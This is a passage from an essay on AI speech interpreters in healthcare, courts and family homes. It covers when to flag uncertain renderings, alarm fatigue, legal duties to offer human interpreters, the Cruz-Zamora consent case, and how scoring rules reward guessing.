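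Some replies don't answer the question. In *An Automated Approach to Examining Conversational Dynamics between People with Dementia and Their Carers*, a carer asks whether someone had baked beans or spaghetti, hears "Yeah", and moves on. An interpreter that translated "Yeah" as whichever breakfast was more likely would be making up the answer. In another exchange, a person with dementia is asked who was best, "you or her", and says "I think I was the strongest", to which the carer replies, "She was strong."

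Researchers disagree about how far to simplify questions for people with dementia. *How Do We Talk With People Living With Dementia About Future Care*, a review, cites advice from general practitioners to use closed questions, but also a survey in which people with mild dementia could answer open ones. *Principles and Strategies of Interviewing People with Advanced Dementia* defends closed and even leading questions, as long as the interviewer checks the answer with the person right away. That interviewer was an experienced care worker who could read residents' faces. An app that works only from sound has less to check answers against, so it should hand over sooner.

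Questions can still help. *Conversational repair in individuals with Alzheimer disease* summarises one study in which people with moderate Alzheimer's disease and their conversation partners usually repaired misunderstandings, although other research found that the healthy partner did most of the repairing. Timing may also help. Coleman, Hu and Williams (2022) analysed 221 videos of family carers talking with relatives who had dementia and linked communication breakdowns to the carer changing the topic. An interpreter should therefore ask about the pills while the patient is still talking about them.

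Sometimes the interpreter should ask someone other than the patient. An interviewee in *Methods and approaches for enhancing communication with people with moderate-to-severe dementia* recalled a woman who kept talking about "the snake on the door". The interviewee thought she was delirious or hallucinating until a supervisor asked whether she was Scottish. "Sneck" is a Scots word for a door latch, and the woman was saying that she wanted to get out. Asking her to repeat herself would only have produced the same word, but a nurse who knew Scots could have explained it.

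The interpreter's question must also be translated correctly. Users of a live translation tool complained that it mistranslated talk about the conversation itself, such as who should speak first, according to *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025). Sometimes the error seemed to introduce a new topic. An interpreter needs only a few such sentences, so a developer could have native speakers translate and record them in each dialect. If the app has no checked translation of "This is the interpreter, I have a question" in the patient's dialect, it should not improvise one.

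### What a flag should contain

A flag is useful only if the nurse can act on it. Nurses can't act on the usual warnings in translation apps because the warnings apply equally to every sentence.

| Flag | What the nurse can do with it |
|---|---|
| "This translation may contain errors." | Nothing, since it is always true. |
| "Confidence: 73%." | Worry, but she doesn't know which word to check. |
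| "She may have been taking them since Sunday." | Ask the patient to remember harder, though the patient may be quite sure. |
| "Interpreter: one word was unclear. She either has or has not taken them since Sunday." | Look in the pill box. |

The last one names the doubtful point, gives both readings and attributes the doubt to the interpreter, in a few seconds. It also begins with the doubt, because if the app gave the more likely reading first, the nurse might write it down before hearing the warning.

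Some evidence supports giving two readings. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people who saw the output of two translation programs understood the text better or found errors more easily. The second version helps only if it differs from the first, and two programs can make the same mistake. Listing options also works only when there are few of them. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 people chose a bartender's reply to the question "What drinks do you have?" When they didn't know what the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if the menu was short and to ask if it was long. An interpreter can give the nurse two readings but shouldn't read out five.

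If the app copies the patient's voice, a guessed word sounds like something she said herself, both to the nurse and to anyone who plays back a recording later. The copied voice should therefore never speak a word that the app has flagged, and the app should give the flag in the separate voice that the interpreter uses for its questions. Turning voice copying off avoids the problem and loses little. Some people, like Condado, care a great deal about their own voice and should be able to choose the copy, but a patient who cannot check the translation also cannot check what is said in her copied voice.

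### Do warnings help the listener?

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes the most relevant experiment. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, together with Google's Chinese translations. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and said how confident they were. They first did this without help. Then 30 of them saw a quality estimate, a program's assessment of how much of the meaning the translation had kept, and 35 saw a back-translation into English. Three bilingual physicians had already rated how dangerous each translation was.

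The quality estimates improved the doctors' overall judgment. A score that rewards correct decisions and penalises confident mistakes rose from 11.2 to 19.6, whereas back-translation left it almost unchanged (7.9 and 8.6). But back-translation was much better at revealing the dangerous errors:

| Instruction (shortened) | Risk from the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
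|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis, restart three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The program itself was part of the trouble, rating two of the nine translations that posed a moderate or greater risk as fully consistent with the original. Even so, the doctors trusted it more than back-translation, which caught more of the harmful errors. Asked how confident they would be using it in their clinic, they rated the quality estimates 2.6 out of 5, while the back-translation group gave Google Translate 1.6. However, back-translation did worse on good translations, making the doctors who used it needlessly suspicious of some of them.

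These results apply to the nurse's half of the conversation. She knows what she said in English, so she can compare it with a back-translation. She can't check the patient's answer this way, because only the patient knows what the original was. The interpreter would have to speak the back-translation to the patient in her dialect, and it would then be a suggestive question with all the problems described above.

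Later experiments with the general public explain why some warnings fail. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to pass on to a neighbour. The participants first decided alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

| Help | Correct decisions | Mental burden (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 4.94 |
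| Explanation written by a language model | 69.3% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 4.06 |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% | 4.00 |

The highlights were the only kind of help that brought no significant improvement. People also found them the most tiring, probably because they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read. The written explanations were popular, but they were the kind of help that most often led people to abandon a correct decision. With most kinds of help, participants remained better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The table of questions worked best because it turned a doubt into a concrete difference, such as two conflicting answers to the same question.

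People who don't know the speaker's language notice few translation errors without help. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 452 visitors to a language museum use translated messages to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker. Those with no Spanish noticed none of the planted errors, including clumsy English that native speakers had spotted in an earlier check. Many relied on the translation without believing it was correct, because they had no way to judge it. Errors made people reconsider whether to use the tool again, but the researchers told them after every message whether they had chosen correctly, and a nurse seldom gets that feedback.

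### Too many flags

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when warnings make help look necessary everywhere. They gave 45 people English translations of spoken French passages. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine translation or spend points on a professional one. A program then tried to answer a question about the passage. Fifteen people saw suspected errors highlighted, 15 saw a French transcript and 15 had no aid.

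The group with highlights had the most correct answers (70%, against 64.6% with no aid) but the lowest score (38.5 points, against 46.9), because people often sent back whatever the software had highlighted. The transcript group scored highest, at 49.8 points, but the transcript helped mainly people with intermediate French. People with only basic French scored lower with it than without it. Each group had only four to seven people at each level of French. The highlighting program could compare each translation with a correct English version, which no live interpreter has, so flags in live use would be less accurate.

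An interpreter that refers every unclear phrase to a professional does little harm if one is always on the line, but a nurse on a busy ward is more likely to stop listening. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in their prescribing software. Staff who learn that most alarms are false start to ignore the true ones, which is known as alarm fatigue.

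Most flags are false because the interpreter gets most utterances right. Suppose it gets three of the 120 utterances in a nurse's visit wrong. A good detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct utterances would raise about 14 flags, 12 of them false. If it flagged only errors it suspected in the 20 utterances about medicines, symptoms or decisions, the nurse would hear two or three flags. Most would still be false, but each would concern something worth checking.

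Flags help only if people act on them. In the first example, flagging cost 7 because a warned nurse would limit the harm of a mistake to 30. If she ignores half of all flags, the average harm of a mistake rises to 65 and flagging costs 14. If she ignores nine in ten, flagging costs 19.6, hardly better than guessing. A needless flag therefore takes up a few seconds and also makes the next flag less useful.

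A system can flag fewer doubts without hiding any that matter by comparing its candidate readings with the nurse's question, much like the question tables in the study by Ki and colleagues. If it can't distinguish "my pills" from "the pills", it can stay silent, because both readings give the nurse the same answer. If the readings differ by a "not", it should alert the nurse. It can show doubts about small details on the screen and interrupt by voice only for those that would change what the nurse does next.

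### Emergencies

In an emergency, waiting is itself harmful, so the app should immediately pass on what it understood and flag what it didn't. Suppose a paramedic asks a German-speaking man with chest pain what he has taken. The app recognises "heart tablets" but can't tell whether he said "zwei" (two) or "drei" (three), which sound so alike that Germans often say "zwo" for two on the phone. Ambulance noise drowns out the name of the medicine. The app should say, "Interpreter: he has taken heart tablets, two or three. I did not catch the name." The paramedic can start from that and look for the packet.

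Suppose the best reading has a 40% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, but a question now carries a penalty of 10 because it takes time, and waiting for a human carries a penalty of 60. The expected penalty is still 19 for flagging, compared with 19.5 for asking first and then flagging, and 60 for handing over. The interpreter should therefore give the paramedic its best reading, flag it as uncertain, and ask afterwards if there is time.

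The AI can also call a human interpreter and keep interpreting in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* points out that software can keep working while it waits for an answer. If the human interpreter corrects an earlier translation, the app or the human interpreter has to tell the paramedic which statement was wrong.

Flagging the doubt and giving both readings is especially useful when one action is safe under either of them. If it is unclear whether a patient said she is allergic to penicillin, a doctor who hears only "no allergies" has no reason to avoid it. If the interpreter gives both readings, the doctor can often choose another antibiotic. When no action is safe under both readings, such as when the doubt is about which leg to operate on, a flag doesn't reduce the harm much, and somebody has to settle the question before anyone acts.

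### The cost of refusing

A system that declines whenever it is unsure can look very accurate because it answers only the easy cases. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and consider both extremes unfit for practical use. An interpreter with low coverage would mainly fail people who have impaired speech or speak dialects or low-resource languages. These people are also the least likely to find a human interpreter at short notice.

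Refusals could be very common. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded requests, about half of which concerned health, and four openly available systems translated them for Portuguese speakers. The English speakers rated only about half of the 1,738 exchanges as usable. An app that refused everything below that standard would have refused the other half, even though these were fluent people reading prepared text aloud. Ratings dropped after speakers learned which questions about their message the listener had answered wrongly, and the drop was about twice as large for Hindi speakers as for white Americans.

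When an interpreter refuses to guess, people will often turn to a worse one. Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in Britain, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Few had any training, and many relied on their own phones and free tools such as Google Translate or ChatGPT. If the hospital's app refuses to interpret the woman's answer, the nurse may well try another app that always gives a translation.

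That is a good argument against refusing lightly, but it doesn't justify guessing. A flagged rendering also keeps the conversation going, and the nurse knows she should check it, which she wouldn't with a guess. If no human interpreter can come, the penalty for handing over might be 70 instead of 15. The option with the lowest penalty is then to ask and, if that fails, to flag, at 11.5, even if the best reading has only a 40% chance of being right. Refusal makes sense when a flag would do little good and the matter can wait. If a patient's answer about a non-urgent operation might be a yes or a no, the surgeon can't safely act on either reading, and postponing the operation until an interpreter is free does less harm than operating on someone who refused.

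The hospital can change this calculation more than the software can. If a phone interpreter who knows the dialect answers within two minutes, a handover might carry a penalty of only 5. Calling one would then carry a lower penalty than flagging, even at a probability of 80%. A machine that often declines is quite useful on a ward where the handover button reaches an interpreter, but a nuisance where none is available.

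If the app understands the nurse but not the patient, it can stop interpreting the patient and keep interpreting the nurse. The nurse can then ask the patient to point to the box she takes her pills from, or to show with her fingers how many she took today. The app should tell both of them what it is doing. The patient should hear this as a recorded sentence in her own dialect, so that she doesn't think the nurse has stopped listening to her.

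## What changes between the hospital, the courtroom and the family home?

The biggest difference is who is responsible for a misunderstanding. A hospital must provide its patients with an interpreter, and a judge must keep a hearing fair. At home, the interpreter may be an app on a son's phone, and no professional code covers what it does.

### The duty to offer a human interpreter

American hospitals and clinics that take federal money must offer a free, qualified interpreter wherever a patient needs one (45 CFR 92.201, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, as it stood on 20 July 2026). The help must be accurate and timely, and it must protect the patient's privacy and her ability to make her own decisions.

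A hospital may rely on an untrained adult who came with the patient in only two cases. In an emergency that threatens someone's safety, a relative may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives, who must then confirm or add to what the relative passed on. Otherwise, the patient herself must ask for the relative to interpret, in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the relative out of the room. The relative must agree, the arrangement must suit the circumstances, and the hospital must document it. A child may interpret only in such an emergency.

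The private request needs a qualified interpreter, even if the patient wants to do without one, because nobody could trust the answer if the son interpreted the question "Are you happy for your son to interpret?"

The same rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations if the text is critical to the patient's rights or care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is technical. A leaflet can wait a day for that review. In England, doctors' practices around Frimley used AI to translate their appointment reminders into six languages, and bilingual staff checked the results.

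Human review of machine translation is hard to apply to live speech. A translator who reads the transcript the next morning may find the missing "not" after the patient has already had the wrong dose, and one who checked every sentence before the nurse heard it would be doing the interpreter's job. The rule's wording also fits speech poorly, because it refers to an "underlying text", and a definition elsewhere in the same regulations describes machine translation as text-based, sometimes with audio input or output. A cascade fits that description because it translates a transcript, but a single model that turns speech into speech arguably doesn't, so a hospital's lawyers could dispute whether the review requirement applies to it. The duty to offer a qualified interpreter applies with either design.

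The rule also requires a remote human interpreter's audio to come without lags or irregular pauses, and any video image to be large enough to show the faces of both the interpreter and the patient. But it sets no maximum error rate for software and does not require software to flag uncertain interpretations.

Two of its provisions would still make sensible instructions for an AI interpreter. Officials judging a hospital's compliance must give substantial weight to the importance of the particular communication, so an app that is good enough for the lunch menu may not be good enough for a question about blood thinners. The emergency provision could apply to a machine almost word for word, with the app interpreting until a human interpreter arrives and reviews what it passed on. If the app has kept a list of the answers it flagged, the interpreter knows which to check first.

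The English approach is looser. In its *Improvement framework* for translation and interpreting (2025), NHS England notes that staff already use AI translation apps widely, and warns about their accuracy and the risk to patients. NHS trusts, which run hospitals, may use AI for interpreting only within their own clear policy and risk assessment, but each trust decides what its policy contains. A useful policy would name the subjects for which an app alone is never enough, such as consent, allergies and doses.

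A hospital's policy on AI interpreters would also specify whom to call when the app hands over. Nottingham's hospitals began building their own pool of interpreters in 2015, starting with Polish speakers. Between 2015 and 2021 the pool saved almost £1 million compared with earlier costs. By March 2024 it had 87 interpreters covering 59 languages and handled 25,000 bookings a year. With a pool like that, an app can hand over to a human interpreter sooner.

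### What hospitals use the devices for

In August 2024 two emergency departments in Northern Ireland, at Craigavon Area and Daisy Hill hospitals, received handheld translators that cover up to 108 languages. According to the Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024), staff use them when a patient arrives without an interpreter, or when the trust cannot find one for an urgent appointment. The main safeguard is that the devices supplement the interpreting service rather than replace it. The pilot was due to run until March 2025, according to Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024). Alison Rooney, operations director of the local federation of doctors' practices, called early feedback "overwhelmingly positive", but the practices had received their devices only the week before. The trust's announcement includes no error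 counts, no comments from patients and no guidance on what staff should do when a translation makes no sense.

St James's in Dublin, Ireland's largest acute hospital, was still looking for an interpreting system in July 2026. It hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, about 26 times a day, mostly in person and mostly for less than an hour, Mc Donagh (2026) reported in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times last year*. The hospital wanted a tool for urgent exchanges and for short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical history.

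An AI interpreter can save a human interpreter a trip across the city for a ten-minute conversation. But even a short conversation can be unsafe, because the answer to a quick question like "Are you allergic to anything?" may be a single mumbled word.

Other hospitals rely partly on prepared material. The Hillingdon Hospitals, in west London, use a tool with thousands of prepared clinical exchanges in more than 50 languages, alongside live machine translation, according to *Additional translation tool supports better patient care*. Ireland's health service, the HSE, has a multilingual aid that emergency staff can use before they request an interpreter or while they wait for one. Prepared material works well for what staff say, because someone has checked it in advance, but it helps little when a patient gives an answer nobody predicted.

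Monash Health (2026), in *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*, describes an Australian trial that starts with ten common languages and keeps professional interpreters for complex care and sensitive conversations. Staff can't always tell beforehand which conversations will need one. A man may mention during a routine dialysis session that he no longer sees the point of it, so the tool needs a way to bring in a human interpreter partway through.

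Emergency departments are noisy and rushed, but their staff can examine the patient, run a blood test and look in her handbag for pills, and delay can be more dangerous than a doubtful translation. A police officer or a judge often has only the words to go on. AI translation that works in an emergency department may therefore not be reliable enough for a police interview or a courtroom, although Emerson (2026) argues in a newspaper column, *Lost in translation*, that it can succeed in most places.

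### Agreeing to a search through Google Translate

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed his questions into Google Translate on a laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. The trooper asked to search the car, took the answer as a yes, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

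In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether Cruz-Zamora had really agreed to a search of his car. The trooper, who used Google Translate to ask him, testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". The program translated the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and translated that back into English as "Can I find the car?" A professional interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora indicated that he did not understand. One came just before the supposed consent, when the trooper asked whether he understood and he said no. The trooper then typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah okay. Yeah... yeah. Go. Yes."

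The car's camera had recorded the answers, but nobody had kept the questions that the trooper typed or the Spanish that appeared on the screen. The court could not tell what question the "yes" had answered. It ruled that the government had not shown consent that was "unequivocal and specific", and excluded the drugs as evidence.

The trooper trusted the translations because the answers seemed "appropriate" to his questions. A nurse at a bedside judges in much the same way, but a frightened person can give appropriate answers for quite a while by guessing what an official wants.

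The government also argued that the trooper had relied on Google in good faith, since someone who knows no Spanish can't tell whether any interpreter, human or machine, is accurate. That is true, and it is the government's strongest argument. But the good-faith exception normally covers an officer who reasonably relies on somebody else's mistake, and the judge did not think this reliance was reasonable. He wrote that an officer might use the app to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when better options exist. The trooper admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, though he hadn't known he could get one.

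A Texas court had reached the opposite result in 2017 on nearly the same Spanish phrase. There, the officer also asked in English while pointing at the trunk, and the driver opened it. The Kansas judge thought this distinguished the two cases, because opening the trunk showed that the driver had understood. In other settings too, an interpreter or its user can look for an action that only makes sense if the person has understood the question.

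Newer software would probably pick a better verb than "buscar", but the trooper's other mistakes had little to do with the software's age. He pressed on after repeated signs of confusion and kept a record of only half the conversation.

A similar case in Pennsylvania involved spoken input. A trooper and a driver passed a phone back and forth and talked into Google Translate. It left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into something about "a bear for the girl", according to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them. In 2021 an appeal court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence.

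For a request of this kind, an interpreting app should play or show a sentence that a professional translated beforehand, and save it with the reply. If the person says he doesn't understand, the app must pass that on every time, even if the officer is already typing the next question.

### Courts with no qualified interpreter

Irish courts spend about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, and in July 2026 they were considering AI to save money (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). The CEPEJ guidelines do not forbid this, but Guideline 14 calls for human oversight, safeguards and a way to verify or correct the output. It also calls for particular caution with spoken exchanges, where meaning may depend on context, ambiguity or the speaker's intention.

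The guideline does not specify who should oversee the AI interpreter. A judge who knows no Somali will not notice if the AI drops the "not" from a Somali answer. Effective oversight requires someone who knows both languages, and if that person has to sit through the hearing, the court saves very little. It could save something if one human interpreter reviewed recordings of several short hearings afterwards, as long as the judge waited for the review before deciding.

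Under Guideline 15, courts should document the interpreting method and technical setting, and periodically review these practices. For software, the file should at least include the product, version and language setting. Without these details, nobody could later work out whether a witness's odd answer came from the wrong dialect setting.

People may turn to a machine because of cost or because no interpreter is available. Under Guideline 4, which covers the second problem, courts should treat every substitute as an exception and apply safeguards. In one of its examples, a court in Vienna can't find a Somali interpreter in time and appoints an authorised one in Berlin, who works by video or phone. In another, the only person who can interpret from Tigré, a language of Eritrea, is a bilingual member of the community. The judge checks that this person is independent, explains the limits of the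 role, keeps the questions short and slow, records the hearing where the law allows, and puts the reasons in the file.

CEPEJ accepts relay interpreting as a last resort. In its example, nobody can interpret directly from Kyrgyz into German, so one interpreter works from Kyrgyz into Russian and another from Russian into German. Each step adds delay and risk of error, so the interpreters prepare a shared glossary and sit where they can see each other and clear up doubts. Software that translates through English also relays, but users normally aren't told, and the program that produces the German has no way to clarify what the Kyrgyz speaker meant.

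Machines are a poor answer to this shortage because they tend to perform worst in the languages for which courts can't find interpreters. Bansal and colleagues found no usable system for written Eritrean Tigrinya, a related language with many more speakers than Tigré. The interpreter in Berlin is a better fallback. If a court does use an app, the safeguards for the community member also suit it, except that a machine can't take an oath, so the court itself has to take responsibility for the result.

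A machine would have one advantage over an interpreter from a small, close-knit community. CEPEJ warns that such an interpreter may be under pressure from local loyalties, or that a witness may fear this. A woman testifying against her husband's family may speak more freely if the interpreter isn't from the same town. But she might prefer a human stranger on a video link to either a machine or a local interpreter.

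### Asylum interviews

An asylum officer often has little evidence beyond the applicant's own account, and compares what she said on different occasions. In 2023, Andrew Deck reported for the news site Rest of World that a US court had rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. In the interviews, she said she had gone through an event alone, but the statement seemed to include other people. A volunteer translator found that an automated tool had changed her "I" to "we".

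An interpreter in an asylum interview should be as careful about who was present and who did what as a hospital interpreter is about a drug dose.

An AI interpreter also needs to choose when to ask about unclear speech. CEPEJ describes an asylum hearing in which the applicant tells her whole story without interruption while an interpreter interprets simultaneously through headsets, and the clarifying questions come afterwards. An AI interpreter that stopped her at every doubtful word could break up an account that she finds hard to give. It should note its doubts and raise them when she has finished, before the officer asks his own questions.

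The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. *Annex III* of the Act lists these uses but has no heading for interpreting, so whether an interpreting system counts as high-risk depends on where an authority uses it and for what. The list includes migration and asylum, and *Migration, asylum and border control management*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives examples of uses under that heading.

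A system that transcribes asylum interviews, translates the transcripts or writes neutral summaries can be exempt from the high-risk class, because the Commission regards this as preparatory work. It loses the exemption if it adds anything the applicant did not say, assesses her credibility, or connects her statements to the legal criteria.

The condition is hard to apply because the classification depends on what a system is *intended* to do, and no developer intends an interpreter to invent things. The example also concerns transcripts, which someone can check against the recording, whereas live interpreting shapes the interview as it happens, because the officer's next question depends on the last rendering. Article 6 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, limits the exemption to systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a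 decision. A live interpreter in an asylum interview seems unlikely to meet that test.

Two more of the Commission's examples matter for interpreting. A program that only highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's earlier and later statements can be exempt. But if both statements are machine translations, the translation will have caused some of the differences, as with the Afghan woman's "we". A program that analyses recorded speech to suggest where an applicant comes from is high-risk if officials use the result to decide her case. An interpreter that recognises dialects does something technically similar to pick the right speech model. It should not show its guess or pass it on, because an officer who saw "probably Iraqi" on the screen next to a woman who says she is Syrian would be unlikely to forget it.

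These duties are not yet in force. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and the rules for migration and asylum will apply from 2 December 2027, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

### At home, the family sets up the interpreter

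Suppose an 82-year-old woman who speaks Turkish and has had a stroke lives with her daughter in Leeds. An English-speaking care worker comes every morning to help her wash and dress. The daughter speaks both languages, but she is often in the next room or at work, so she has put an interpreting app on a tablet in the kitchen.

In the family home, the daughter chose the app, pays for it, controls the settings and can read the history. The hospital and court rules don't apply to her, and when she interprets herself, she may do it as she pleases. She answers for her mother because it is faster. She corrects the dates her mother gives, and leaves out what the doctor said about the second scan because it would keep her mother awake. She does most of this out of kindness, and some of it draws on useful knowledge of her mother. Relatives make more errors than trained interpreters, but a daughter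 may be the only person who understands her mother's speech, as Lobo came to understand Condado's.

The app should serve both people in the conversation, whoever owns it, and each of them should control their own words. A daughter can say anything she likes in her own name, but the app should not present her words as her mother's.

In the family home, the app has to make clear who said each thing. Human interpreters can say "I" for the speaker because everyone sees who is talking. In a kitchen with three people and one loudspeaker, "I'm fine" could come from anyone, so the app should put a name first ("Mother: I'm fine") or use a clearly different voice for each person. Relatives can sound alike, and they talk over each other. If the app doesn't know who spoke, it should say so, because attributing a daughter's "yes" to her mother is as bad as inventing one.

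### When the daughter says "She means yes"

The care worker asks whether the mother would like a shower. The mother says "Boş ver", roughly "never mind". The daughter calls out in English from the doorway, "She means yes."

If the app says "Yes, please", the care worker will start undressing a woman who may just have declined. It should say "Mother: Never mind" and keep the daughter's remark separate, as hers. Then it should translate that remark into Turkish, so that the mother hears "Your daughter says that you mean yes." This step is the easiest to forget because the daughter was talking to the care worker, but the mother can object to a remark about her only if she knows about it. CEPEJ has judges announce at the start of a hearing that the interpreter will interpret everything, partly to prevent side conversations.

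She may not object even then, out of deference or tiredness, so her silence proves little. The daughter may also be right. Some people with aphasia say "no" when they mean "yes", and perhaps this woman has accepted favours all her life by saying "never mind". The care worker now has both statements, and can hold out the towel and see whether the mother takes it. If she reaches for it, that is better evidence than another "yes", like the opened trunk in Texas.

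Other situations in the same kitchen call for the same separation of voices:

| What happens | What the interpreter does | What it leaves to the people |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter answers before her mother can. | Renders the answer as the daughter's and, if the mother was trying to speak, says so. | The care worker asks the mother again. |
| The mother says she fell on Monday, and the daughter says it was Wednesday. | Renders both days, each with its speaker. | They work it out, or the care worker notes both. |
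| A visiting doctor mentions a tumour, and the daughter tells the app not to translate that. | Does not leave it out quietly. Tells the doctor what the daughter has asked for. | The doctor finds out from the mother how much she wants to know. |
| The mother makes a sound that could be a word. | Says that it heard something it did not understand. | The daughter can say what she thinks it was, in her own name. |

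The third case is the hardest because in many families and countries, people expect a doctor to tell the relatives first, and some old people don't want to hear the word "cancer". A rule that forces the word on them would be cruel. But the right not to know belongs to the mother. A doctor can ask her, preferably without the daughter in the room, whether she wants to hear the results herself or would like someone else to deal with them. If the app softens the word on its own, or because the daughter asked, the doctor will believe that the mother knows.

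### Will and preferences

Sometimes nobody can find out what the mother wants. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN disability convention, gave guidance for such cases in its General Comment No. 1 (2014). If it is not practicable to determine a person's will and preferences even after significant efforts, the people around her should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their own view of her best interests.

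If the mother can no longer answer questions about moving to a care home, a family going by her best interests would ask where she would be safest. Under the Committee's standard, they would ask what she would choose, judging from how she has lived, what she used to say about care homes and how she reacts when they visit one. The two answers can differ. General comments carry weight but do not bind courts, and the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales still uses the best-interests standard, though whoever decides must consider the person's past and present wishes.

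"Interpretation" here means a judgement about a person's life, not translation. An AI interpreter should not make that judgement, although it does something that looks similar whenever it picks the likeliest sentence. The software estimates what is likely from data about millions of other people. Even if most patients who mumble after "Would you like some soup?" want soup, that is no evidence that a woman who has hated soup since childhood wants it.

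The other reason is accountability. If the daughter tells a social worker that her mother would want to stay at home, the social worker can ask how she knows, the mother's brother can disagree, and a court can overrule them all. If the app makes the same judgement and translates the mother's unclear speech as "I want to stay at home", the family, the social worker and perhaps a judge will take the sentence as her own words, without knowing there was a judgement to dispute.

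The standard also applies only after real efforts to find out. The Mental Capacity Act similarly requires others to first take all practicable steps to help the person decide. An app's failure to understand her does not meet that requirement. She may need a human interpreter who knows her dialect, a speech therapist, a picture board, or a better time of day. If the app reports that it "could not obtain an answer", people should look for help rather than assume she has nothing to say.

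An app that guesses well could spare a tired family trouble, and a wrong guess about soup or showers does little harm if the mother can refuse. The case for guessing is much weaker when the subject is money, medicine or where she will live, because the people who benefit from a convenient guess may be the ones who set up the app.

### Privacy from relatives and signs of abuse

A saved conversation can help a doctor check what a patient said, but on a family tablet it also lets a son read what his mother told the care worker. She may have said that she is lonely, wants to change her will, or doesn't like her son-in-law. In a home, the interpreter should therefore save nothing by default, and tell her in her own language if someone has turned the history on. European data protection law mostly exempts what people do within their own household, so it restricts the company behind the app far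 more than the son.

A care agency can avoid much of this by sending its staff with their own device. The American hospital rule about asking in private is also worth borrowing. At a first visit, a professional interpreter could ask the mother, with the family out of the room, who may speak for her and who may see her conversations. She may well answer "my daughter, for everything", and the care worker can then rely on that with a better conscience.

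Suppose the mother says quietly, "He takes my money," while her son is in the next room. The app has to give the care worker exactly that. It should not soften the sentence to "He looks after my money", even though that may well be more common, or turn it into an accusation of theft, since she may mean that he collects her pension for her. If the verb was unclear, the app should flag it. It should show the translation on the screen or play it through an earpiece, because the son could hear a loudspeaker. A care worker should be able to switch to that quiet mode before she asks anything delicate.

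Some developers will also want the software to detect abuse and raise an alarm. The idea is worth considering because an isolated old woman may have no one else to tell, but it could also harm her or her family. Facilitated communication produced accusations of abuse that nobody had made, and investigators acted on them. A recogniser that mishears slurred speech could likewise cause an innocent son to be accused. If her son is abusing her, an alarm on the family's own tablet could warn him and leave her alone with him afterwards.

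The care worker can see things that the microphone misses. In the General Comment, the UN committee lists signs of undue influence by a helper, including fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation between the helper and the person being helped. If the mother stops talking whenever her son comes in, the care worker may notice, and she usually has an employer with a procedure for reporting such worries. She should arrange for someone to see the mother alone, with a qualified human interpreter who has no connection to the family, and bring the exact words that the app picked up, with any uncertain words marked.

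## How could this behaviour be trained?

Developers train a model to raise its score, so its behaviour depends on what the score rewards. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns more on average than saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models scored this way to students who bluff in exams. Of the ten popular language model tests it examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth can mark "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

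Tests of speech software also reward guessing. Word error rate counts a missing word as an error, just like a wrong word, so a recogniser loses nothing by guessing a word it is unsure of. Most translation tests compare the output with a reference translation, and Sperber and colleagues warn that many habits of good human interpreters could lower such scores. If an app says "Interpreter: one word was unclear", its score falls because the reference doesn't contain that sentence.

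### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how sure it has to be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can then expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

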